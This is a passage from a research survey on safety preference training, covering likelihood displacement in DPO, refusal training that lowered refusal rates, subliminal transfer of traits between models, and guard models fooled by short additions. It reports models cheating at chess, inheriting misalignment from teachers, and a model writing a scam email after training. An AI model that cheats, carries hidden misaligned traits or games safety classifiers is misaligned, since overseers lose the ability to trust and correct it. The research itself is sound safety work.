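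This explanation comes from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Unintentional Unalignment* named likelihood displacement. They call the displacement benign when probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. In a real model, training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the preferred answer's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one pair of single-token answers, the preferred token would never lose probability if the hidden embedding stayed fixed.

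### Training on "No" can raise "Yes"

Other researchers had blamed displacement on small models, large datasets or long answers. To rule out these causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They briefly fine-tuned the models on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO. They also repeated the test with up to ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

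| Model | Trained to prefer | Fall in preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

When the two tokens had similar meanings, the opposite answer often became more likely. The vectors in Gemma-2B fit the invented example. The difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of length only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

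The catastrophic shifts did not always last. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average after five steps, but by step 25 the biggest gains were for "no" and "No" with a space in front, which mean the same as the preferred token. In the Gemma-2B test with "No" and the Llama test with "Sure", the preferred token's probability had risen by more than 0.8 after 100 steps. These experiments show that displacement can reverse a model's answer even in the simplest case, but the result may depend on when training stops.

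### Similarity inside the model

Longer answers have a hidden embedding at every token. From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derive a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which adds up the embeddings of each answer and compares the totals:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle a,b\rangle-\lVert a\rVert^2,\qquad a=\sum_{k}h(x,y_{w,<k}),\qquad b=\sum_{k}h(x,y_{l,<k}).$$

Here $h(x,y_{w,<k})$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the preferred answer $y_w$, and $y_l$ is the other answer. Angle brackets denote the inner product, and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the inner product of $a$ with itself. A high score means the totals are similar, and it predicts more displacement.

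The CHES score simplifies the exact expression, which gives every pair of embeddings its own coefficient. CHES sets all the coefficients to one because most were positive (69 percent on average). Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two general-purpose preference datasets. They sorted the preference pairs by score, took 512 from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the scores in a group, the more probability its preferred answers lost. Neither edit distance nor a comparison of only the final embeddings predicted the losses.

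CHES also tends to be higher when the worse answer is longer, because nearly all inner products between embeddings are positive and a longer answer adds more of them. The researchers therefore divided each total by the length of its answer when selecting safety data.

### How refusal training produced fewer refusals

In the main safety experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and sampled two answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, that answer became the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model picked the preferred answer.

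Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70 percent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. One request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in a single sentence and offered other help in both answers, but after DPO it wrote the email.

On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, with similar falls on prompts held back for testing. Choosing at random between answers of the same type gave similar results, as did training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals. Training on a preference between two equally safe answers still changes the model's weights, even though the preference contains no information about safety.

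The fall might have been smaller with a lower learning rate, since the researchers chose the highest rate that kept training stable. They don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and developers have often used DPO successfully.

### Do edited drafts carry the same risk?

A sufficient correction is safer than its draft, whereas two refusals are equally safe. In Razin and colleagues' data, pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. The claim-level edit of the hiring advice should therefore be less risky than the word-level edit, which keeps the discriminatory advice. But the refusals and non-refusals in the experiment were not edits of each other, so a correction that keeps most of its draft's words may have a higher score even when it removes the harm.

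A one-word edit can also closely recreate the single-token experiments. If two answers differ only in their last word, DPO in effect compares two single words, as it did with "No" and "Never". When a reviser replaces "girls" with "women", the model's vectors for the two words are probably similar. Training on the difference between them could make a third word more likely, and that word might be worse than either.

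Training on several corrections of one draft may add to the problem. Razin and colleagues show that displacement gets worse when the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to a similar prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise found that training on one pair affects related answers in other pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues' chains of edits come close to the case Razin and colleagues describe, because each intermediate version is the better answer in one pair and the worse answer in the next. This overlap might have contributed to the collapse CH-Wang and colleagues saw with DPO, but they did not test it.

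The evidence on edit distance is mixed. Razin and colleagues recount that *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) showed that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement in controlled settings. In Razin and colleagues' own tests on general-purpose data, including UltraFeedback, the preferred answers usually became more probable whatever the edit distance. But UltraFeedback pairs answers that different models wrote separately, so even its closest pairs may be much further apart than a draft and a minimal edit. The tests show that edit distance is a poor predictor of displacement in ordinary preference data, but they don't rule out displacement from minimal edits.

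Translation offers a test on real edits. Berger, Exel and colleagues (*Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, 2024) trained a model on machine translations that people had corrected. They used identity preference optimization (IPO) instead of DPO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the answers. The table gives scores out of 100 from an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
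|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| IPO only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the corrected translations | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO with a fine-tuning term | 97.6 | 94.8 |

Training on the edits did not cause a collapse, and preference training after fine-tuning improved the results slightly. Without fine-tuning, preference training did badly in Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Preference training can widen the gap between two improbable answers without making either one probable. The Russian data also gave IPO few differences to learn from, because editors had left 57 percent of the translations unchanged. These results suggest fine-tuning on corrections before using them as preference pairs, but translation scores can't show whether a model became less safe.

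### Close in wording, close inside the model

DPO works better when the two answers differ little in wording, because the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn. But training can hurt if the model's internal representations of the answers are too similar, because the update then depends on the remaining differences, which may favor a third answer. Two answers can be similar in wording but not in representation, or the reverse. The examples below are likely cases, but a developer would have to check them in the model being trained.

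| | Similar inside the model | Different inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | The hiring advice with and without "silly" | "Ask mothers about childcare" and "Don't ask mothers about childcare" |
| Different wording | Two refusals in different words | A refusal and a harmful answer |

Good training pairs for minimal edits belong in the top right cell. Edit distance can't distinguish them from pairs in the top left cell, but CHES might. A developer can compute CHES before training by running the model once over every pair.

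Probability is a third kind of closeness. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, rate a pair by dividing its difference in quality by its other differences:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here $r$ is the difference between the two answers' scores from a reward model, $e$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. Across many datasets, the average rating had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on a test of general helpfulness. Improvement also tended to be greater when $e$ and $p$ were smaller.

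Pairs of answers that are closer in wording can differ more in log-probability. Pairs written by Gemma 2 were closer in wording than pairs written by Llama 2 (370 tokens apart against 427), but their difference in log-probability under Llama 2 was much larger (92 against 32). Llama 2 improved more when it trained on its own answers. Even the closest pairs in these experiments were hundreds of tokens apart, so the benefit of closeness may not extend to edits of a few words.

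*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a small difference in log-probability between two answers as a warning sign, and calls a pair "noisy" if the difference is 3 or less. A one-word edit can exceed that threshold. If the model gives the draft's word a probability of 0.9 and the correction's word 0.01, that word alone contributes a difference of 4.5. Two unrelated answers would count as noisy if they happened to be equally probable.

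### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to fix their refusal training. They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, added a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, or replaced the pairs with refusals and non-refusals that people had labeled. The middle columns show the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers.

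| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the 5 percent least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose most |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the fine-tuning term did, even though the preferred answers still lost probability. For Llama, their log-probability fell by 27.7, which makes a typical preferred wording about a trillion times less probable. The probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. A developer who tracked only the probability of the preferred answers would therefore have chosen the wrong remedy for this task.

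This filtering discarded nearly all the data. It kept five percent of the training set, about 18 pairs, and refusals fell again when the researchers kept more than 15 percent. Filtering a set of minimal edits this way could remove the subtle corrections that the developer most wanted the model to learn. The method in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* avoids pairs of two refusals from the start, because it pairs safe answers with harmful ones.

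Refusal rates on unsafe prompts also can't show whether a model has started refusing everything. *DOG-DPO* (2026), another method that selects safety pairs before training, checks for this with 250 safe prompts and a test of general knowledge.

Simpler filters may not work. When Chen and colleagues removed their noisy pairs, DPO did about as well on general helpfulness as it did with all the pairs. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.9 percent of comparisons with filtering and 32.6 percent without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that CHES might identify troublesome pairs more accurately.

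### Controlling each answer's probability

Another remedy is to keep all the pairs but stop the better answer from losing probability. A fine-tuning term, like the one Meta added for Llama 3, directly raises the better answer's probability. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, penalizes the model when the better answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. In the invented example, the penalty would apply to the possible result, where refusal A falls from 0.70 to 0.42, but not to the intended one. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a language model trained this way, says that DPO-Positive outperforms DPO especially when the edit distance is small. DPO-Positive is therefore an obvious candidate for minimal edits, but Razin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

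Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO also stops teaching safe answers too early. The strength of its push on a pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_s)-g_\theta(y_h)\,]\big),$$

where $y_s$ is the safe answer, $y_h$ the harmful one and $g_\theta$ the change in log-probability since training began. With $\beta=0.1$, this value starts at 0.5. If the harmful answer's log-probability falls by 50 while the safe answer's stays the same, it drops to 0.007, and training almost stops before the safe answer has gained anything.

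In *MCP Safety Training* (2025), researchers used DPO on 4,410 pairs to train models to refuse harmless-looking requests that exploit a model's connections to outside software. By their strictest measure, the best model still failed to refuse two-thirds of the test attacks, though they did not establish that DPO was the reason.

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), gives each answer its own term:

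$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x\oplus y_{h,<k})-\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,g_\theta(y_h)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the safe answer. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the opening of the harmful answer follows the prompt, which trains the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. The second term lowers the harmful answer's probability, with a push that fades as the probability falls, while the push on the safe answer does not fade. Zhao and colleagues report that this training made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B much harder to jailbreak, especially when attackers supplied the first words of a harmful answer. Their pairs consisted of refusals and the answers of a deliberately jailbroken model, so the refusals replaced the harmful answers rather than editing them. APO-zero also controls the two answers separately, but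 its push on the better answer fades.

Chen and colleagues' method, ComPO, tries more than a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer before updating it, and records which ones make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. It uses the successful changes to choose the direction of the update, or skips the update if too few succeed. In one check on Llama 3, the better answer became about 3 percent more probable and the worse one about 10 percent less.

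Applying ComPO to 100 noisy pairs, after DPO on the rest, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 32.9 to 35.8 percent. An extended version that limits drift from the starting model also improved on DPO alone for two newer models, from 15.3 to 18.6 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 38.3 to 42.6 percent for Gemma-3-4B-it. On a different benchmark, however, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored lower with ComPO (10.5 percent) than with DPO (14.4 percent). All these tests measured general helpfulness, so they don't show whether ComPO would have prevented the fall in refusals.

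When applied to minimal edits, remedies that include fine-tuning reinforce any harm the reviser overlooked, even in an opening shared by the draft and the revision, which would cancel out under DPO. DOOR pushes the revision's probability up and the draft's down. If no part of the draft follows the prompt, these pushes cancel at first on the shared opening, but the upward push outweighs the downward one as the draft becomes less probable.

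## What does an edited answer inherit from the model that drafted it?

If a reviser changes 5 tokens of a 100-token draft, 95 of the 100 tokens in the fine-tuning loss still come from the draft, including any harm the reviser left in. Those tokens help protect the trained model's other abilities if it wrote the draft, but if another model did, they may pass on that model's habits, even when every sentence looks harmless.

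### What the unchanged words teach

The unchanged words make up a smaller share of the loss than of the text. With the probabilities from the first section, 0.9 for unchanged words and 0.01 for new ones, the unchanged words contribute about 10 of a total loss of 33. But training pushes each token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, and by that measure the unchanged words still account for about two-thirds of the total push.

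Much of that push cancels out if the model being trained also wrote the drafts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer $y$ more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, these gradients average to zero when a model trains on its own answers in the proportions in which it gives them. This holds only at the start of training, because repeated passes over the same drafts make them more probable, and only for unedited answers, because editing changes the proportions.

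Suppose a model writes 100 drafts about hiring. In 20 it insults mothers and advises questioning them about childcare, in 10 it gives the same advice politely, and the other 70 are fine. A reviser who deletes only the insults leaves 30 polite but discriminatory answers. A model that learned to match the revised drafts would stop insulting mothers, but it would give discriminatory advice as often as before, and the polite version three times as often.

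If another model wrote the drafts, training on the unchanged words pushes the trained model to write like that drafter. This happened in Constitutional AI, where a separate model wrote the drafts and revisions.

### Closeness and forgetting

Fine-tuning on new material often damages abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) reduced this damage by having Llama 2 7B Chat restate each reference answer in its own words, then fine-tuning it on the restatements. The table gives percentages for training on OpenFunctions, a dataset that teaches models to call software functions.

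| Training targets | Calling functions | Math | Writing code | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 |
| Original reference answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 |
| The model's restatements | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 |

The model learned the new skill slightly better from answers restated in its own words, and it kept its math and coding ability. With Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the share of safe answers to jailbreaks fell from 88.9 to 26.5 percent after training on the original answers, but only to 72.7 percent after training on the restated ones. The safety test only searched for keywords, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large.

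Later work attributes the effect to on-policy data, meaning text that the model being trained writes itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does at similar performance on the new task. Forgetting depended on how far the new model's probabilities over possible answers on that task had moved from the old model's, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, attribute the advantage to the on-policy data itself rather than to the penalty on drift that reinforcement learning often includes. They suggest that approximately on-policy data, which is more efficient to obtain, may be enough.

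A lightly edited draft seems a good candidate for approximately on-policy data, because the model wrote most of it. However, these experiments compared training methods, not edit sizes. KL divergence also depends on probabilities, not word counts, so five very improbable words could move a model further than a complete restatement in its own style. A developer could have the model restate the reviser's correction, then check that the harm has not come back.

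Preserving old behavior is also a mixed blessing in safety training, since the old behavior includes whatever led to the unsafe draft.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, one model (the student) picks up a trait from another (the teacher) by training on text that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that Cloud's team told a teacher it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. Students trained on the numbers named owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers fine-tuned to behave badly also passed on their bad behavior through numbers.

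The effect usually requires the teacher and the student to share a base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base from 27.3 to 44.1 percent. A student with a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a Nemotron student whose teacher had not been trained to count.

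More worrying traits also passed between models with the same base. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5 percent of those prompts and never for others. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. A student that learned the French habit from text alone needed 50 times as much data and reached 17 percent at best. A corrected answer is only text, so the letter-counting result, which also used only text, is a better guide to what such an answer could pass on.

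In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why a shared base model matters. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a direction they call a steering vector. The shift changes what the model says about animals, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks. A student with the same base can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it love owls. In another model, the same numbers are not tied to owls in this way. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote, its students picked up almost none of the trait. Dubiński and colleagues found that a single vector could not fully reproduce the letter-counting skill, so this explanation may not cover complex traits.

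### Does paraphrasing remove the trait?

Early explanations focused on tokens that happen to be linked inside the model, so that making a certain number more probable also makes "owl" more probable. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they trained only on tokens without such links, and traced it to divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

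Divergence tokens could be ordinary words like "also" or "usually". A safety reviser has no reason to change them unless they are harmful, so a minimal edit would probably leave most of them in place.

Paraphrasing changes many more words, but it doesn't help if the biased model does the paraphrasing. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models biased toward particular animals paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and discarded any paraphrase that a second model judged unfaithful. Students of the dolphin-biased teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 for three other animals. The dolphin effect was almost as strong, at 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins.

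Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, report that paraphrasing often failed to stop the transfer, but they paraphrased only the prompts and left the teacher's answers unchanged. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a neutral model paraphrased a biased model's answers, which is closer to a safety rewrite. Replacing most of the drafter's words should remove most of the signal, but the new words could carry the reviser's traits. That risk would be greatest if the reviser and the trained model shared a base model.

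### Could safety corrections pass on a drafter's faults?

None of these studies trained a model on corrected versions of unsafe drafts, so it is only a hypothesis that a minimal edit could remove the visible harm and still pass on the drafter's tendency to cause it.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The researchers fine-tuned teacher models to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then had them answer harmless prompts on many topics. Another model removed every answer that looked misaligned. For Llama 3.1 8B, student models trained on the remaining answers still gave misaligned responses 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model and 83.3 percent for the teachers. Minimal-edit revision is similar in that the words left unchanged have also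 been checked for problems.

Some of this transfer may come from subtly bad advice that the filter missed. The figure fell to 25.6 percent when the teachers instead answered math problems, which leave little room for bad advice. Fine-tuning on math can itself weaken a model's safety, as Yang and colleagues also found. But Askin and colleagues found that well-behaved teachers restored alignment in misaligned students with every data source tested, which suggests that the teacher matters more than the subject.

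Replacing the drafter's words may not be enough to prevent misalignment if a misaligned model also supervises the training. In another experiment, the students wrote all the text and the teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each of their tokens, but the students still became misaligned, at a rate of 67.2 percent. Most revision pipelines don't use token-level feedback, so they may be less exposed.

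The effect may not be robust. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, a student model's answers expressed a preference for wolves 50.4 percent of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 12.9 percent of the time without a system prompt. The LoRA finding is disputed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) cites a post whose title says that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank, given enough data and the right learning rate. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences transferred in all eight of its new training tasks, which also used LoRA.

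To test directly whether minimally edited drafts transmit hidden traits, researchers could collect drafts from a harmful model and a safe model with the same base. They could have one reviser make a minimal edit and a full rewrite of each draft, then train identical students on each resulting dataset. If they do, students trained on the harmful model's minimally edited drafts should behave worse than those trained on the safe model's, even when inspectors find no difference in the texts. The gap should shrink with full rewrites.

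Developers can draft with the model they intend to train, or limit how far it drifts early in training. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalized KL divergence from the starting model throughout the first pass over the data, then gradually relaxed the penalty. In their math experiments, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal from 3.3 to 0.85 percentage points, and the models kept nearly all their gains in math. They could not test the penalty on misalignment because they could not reliably make misalignment transfer in their models. The penalty would also slow the learning of the correction itself.

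### What survives when one model rewrites another's draft

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) presents ReDiPO, a method meant to preserve a drafter's ideas through a rewrite. Models trained to be helpful and safe tend to give the same few answers to open-ended questions, whereas the pretrained models they come from give more varied ones. Samuel and colleagues therefore had the trained model rewrite the pretrained model's drafts in its own style, while keeping their topic, answer, stance, tone and facts.

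One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites from each of three models. The rewrites fully kept the topic in 24 cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 21 for OLMo 3 7B and 15 for Qwen3 4B. Counting those that partly kept it, the totals were 26, 28 and 21. Many of the Qwen failures started from empty or incoherent drafts.

The researchers then used DPO to favor unusual answers over common ones of similar quality, using both the rewrites and the trained model's own answers. In ten attempts at a question, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.6 to 6.0 for Qwen and from 5.6 to 7.4 for OLMo. Without the rewriting step, OLMo reached 6.6. Choosing the pairs at random gave only 5.8, so the pretrained model's ideas had little effect unless the preference labels favored them.

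The pretrained models complied with 41 to 55 percent of harmful requests in a standard safety test, but the models trained with ReDiPO did not become less safe. Their compliance rates fell slightly. Llama's, for example, fell from 22.5 to 19.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that rewriting removes a drafter's faults, because the training prompts were mostly harmless and a safety filter removed 1 to 2 percent of the answers after rewriting. An instruction to preserve an answer's stance would also preserve a harmful stance, so a rewrite of the hiring advice could replace every word and still tell the owner to question mothers.

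### Does self-correction go deeper than the wording?

A model that revises its own draft may produce a safer answer without much change in its internal activity. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) tested models with general instructions such as "please do not be biased". If the models had really reconsidered, their hidden states (the numbers they compute while writing) should have become less similar to those associated with toxicity or bias. The answers improved, but this similarity did not clearly drop. The paper's "superficial hypothesis" is that the instruction makes moral wording more likely without helping the model recognize what was wrong. Other evidence for it includes toxic phrases the models missed and corrections that only added text to the original answer.

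*Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) also examines outside feedback and written reasoning, and concludes that moral self-correction is not an innate ability. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the superficial hypothesis, and suggests that models may have seen similar exchanges during pretraining. These studies examine models while they correct answers, not after training on the corrections. Their evidence also depends on how well a similarity score measures immorality inside a model.

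A superficial revision process can still produce good training targets, because fine-tuning uses only the revised text. Bai and colleagues' largest model improved its drafts even when its critiques were inaccurate. But minimal edits are harder to make than full replacements. A model that can only imitate how safe answers sound can write a new answer, but it may not be able to identify which words of the draft to change.

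## How should a training objective decide how much to change?

To have a program choose among possible corrections, a developer has to turn "remove the harm and change little else" into a formula. One option is to minimize the sum of harm and edit size. Another is to find the smallest edit that brings the draft's harm under a limit. The limit suits safety training better, but it works only as well as the measure of harm. Neither formula helps much when the request itself seeks harm, because no small edit of the draft is right.

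### A weighted sum or a limit

Let $H(y)$ be the harm in a correction $y$, from 0 to 1, and $D(y)$ its edit distance from the draft, divided by the length of the longer text. The weighted sum picks the correction with the lowest value of

$$\lambda H(y)+D(y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much editing it is worth doing to remove a unit of harm. With a limit $\tau$, the formula becomes

$$\min_y\; D(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(y)\le\tau.$$

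The next table applies the weighted sum to the hiring advice, with invented harm scores. The polite version is "Mothers of young children may need more sick days, so ask them about childcare first." The short claim-level edit is "Ask them about availability first."

| Text | $D$ | $H$ | Total, $\lambda=1$ | Total, $\lambda=2$ | Total, $\lambda=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged draft | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 5.40 |
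| Word-level edit | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 3.19 |
| Polite version | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 3.03 |
| Short claim-level edit | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Claim-level edit | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| Refusal | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below a weight of about 0.47, the formula leaves the insult in place. At a weight of 1, the word-level edit ranks first. It still advises the owner to question mothers about childcare, but it changes so little that its small size outweighs that harm. The short claim-level edit ranks first at a weight of 2, and the refusal ranks first at 6.

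A developer might choose a weight of 2, but the right weight depends on the length of the answer. If the same sentence appears in a 160-word answer, both edits become ten times smaller as a share of the text, and the short claim-level edit scores best at any weight from 0.125 to well above 6. With a weight of 1, the objective would remove the discriminatory advice from a long answer but keep it in a one-line answer, where it is just as harmful. Counting edits without dividing by length avoids this problem, but harm that takes many words to repair is then more likely to be left in.

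A limit of 0.1 rules out the draft, the word-level edit and the polite version at any length, however close they are. People can also debate the limit as a question about harm alone, and set it lower for poison recipes than for blunt remarks. They can still get it wrong, since a limit of 0.4 lets the polite version through and a limit of 0.02 allows only the refusal.

Even with a good limit, the formula ranks the short claim-level edit above the full one, so the owner loses the reason for asking. Edit distance counts a deleted reason the same as a deleted insult. To protect useful content, $D$ would have to measure how much of it is lost, for example by counting the draft's acceptable points that are missing from the correction.

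Safe RLHF, an earlier method cited in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), trains a model under a limit on harm. Methods of this kind usually raise the weight on harm while harm is above the limit and lower the weight once harm falls below it, so nobody has to guess the weight. If the limit applies to average harm, though, some answers can exceed it as long as others stay well below.

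### When a classifier sets the limit

If a classifier supplies the harm score, the smallest passing edit is the text nearest the draft that the classifier accepts, so any harm the classifier misses can remain. Suppose a classifier trained on rude language gives the draft 0.70, the word-level edit 0.08 and every other text 0.03 or less. With a limit of 0.1, the formula now picks the word-level edit, the same harmful text that the weighted sum picked.

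Researchers also search for small edits for other purposes. A counterfactual edit is a small change that changes a classifier's output, which can show what the output depended on. An adversarial example is a small change that changes the output even though the correct answer stays the same. A formula that selects the smallest passing edit doesn't distinguish repairs from adversarial examples, because both are short edits that pass.

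A classifier's low error rate offers less protection when the search tests many variants. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1 harmful text in 100, and the search tests 100 harmful variants that are closer to the draft than any real repair. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one variant passes is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. If one does pass, the formula will select it over the repair because it is closer to the draft.

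*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models from six families. Guard models are classifiers that screen a chatbot's answers. A short addition that left the harmful content untouched could change a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. The researchers trace this to training data in which one surface feature almost always appeared with the "harmless" label. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers were much less affected. In a long answer, a short addition is a smaller edit than almost any repair, so a search for the smallest edit that passes the guard would favor it. But the researchers inserted the additions on purpose, so their results don't show how often an automatic reviser would find one by chance.

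The weighted sum has the same weakness because it relies on the same score. In Yu and colleagues' detoxification training, a heavier weight on safety could not remove toxicity that the reward classifier missed.

One response is to use several classifiers. If two classifiers each wrongly accept 1 harmful text in 100, and their errors are independent, the 63 percent chance falls to 1 percent. But two classifiers that both look for rudeness will both pass the polite hiring advice, so the classifiers need to look for different things, and they may then disagree. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports scores from several judges for the same answers. Llama Guard, a guard model, classified 92.5 percent of an untrained model's answers as unsafe, but only 44.6 percent after training on stock refusals. The trained model scored slightly worse than the untrained one, at 0.290 against 0.261, on StrongREJECT,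 a rubric that grades how convincing and specific any harmful help is.

A developer can also leave a margin by setting the limit lower than necessary. With a limit of 0.05, the word-level edit fails at 0.08, but the polite version still passes at 0.03. A margin helps when the classifier scores harm slightly too low, but not when it can't detect the harm. It also rejects some sound corrections, which makes refusals more likely to be chosen.

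Human reviewers can catch harmful texts that a safety classifier misses, but only if they check the texts it passed. In *Exploring Intrinsic Alignments within Text Corpus* (AAAI 2025), Liang, Wang and colleagues used a classifier that was 81 percent accurate and had five annotators review the answers it flagged as unsafe. This corrects false alarms but leaves in all the harmful answers the classifier missed.

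Human reviewers' time is probably best spent on ambiguous requests. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic grader with human ratings of harm on a scale from 0 to 3. The grader's scores averaged 0.08 below the human ratings for both clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, but 0.71 below for requests that could be either. The comparison covered 120 prompts and one model's answers, so the figures are rough. Reviewers would also need to look past an answer's tone and check what it claims, recommends and assumes.

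### When the request itself seeks harm

If a user asks how to steal from a shop and the draft explains how, the instructions that make the draft useful also make it harmful. Asking for the smallest edit is a mistake here, because the closest text that passes a safety check may be the same plan in vaguer words. The correction has to replace the draft, and the developer has to decide how much help the replacement should offer.

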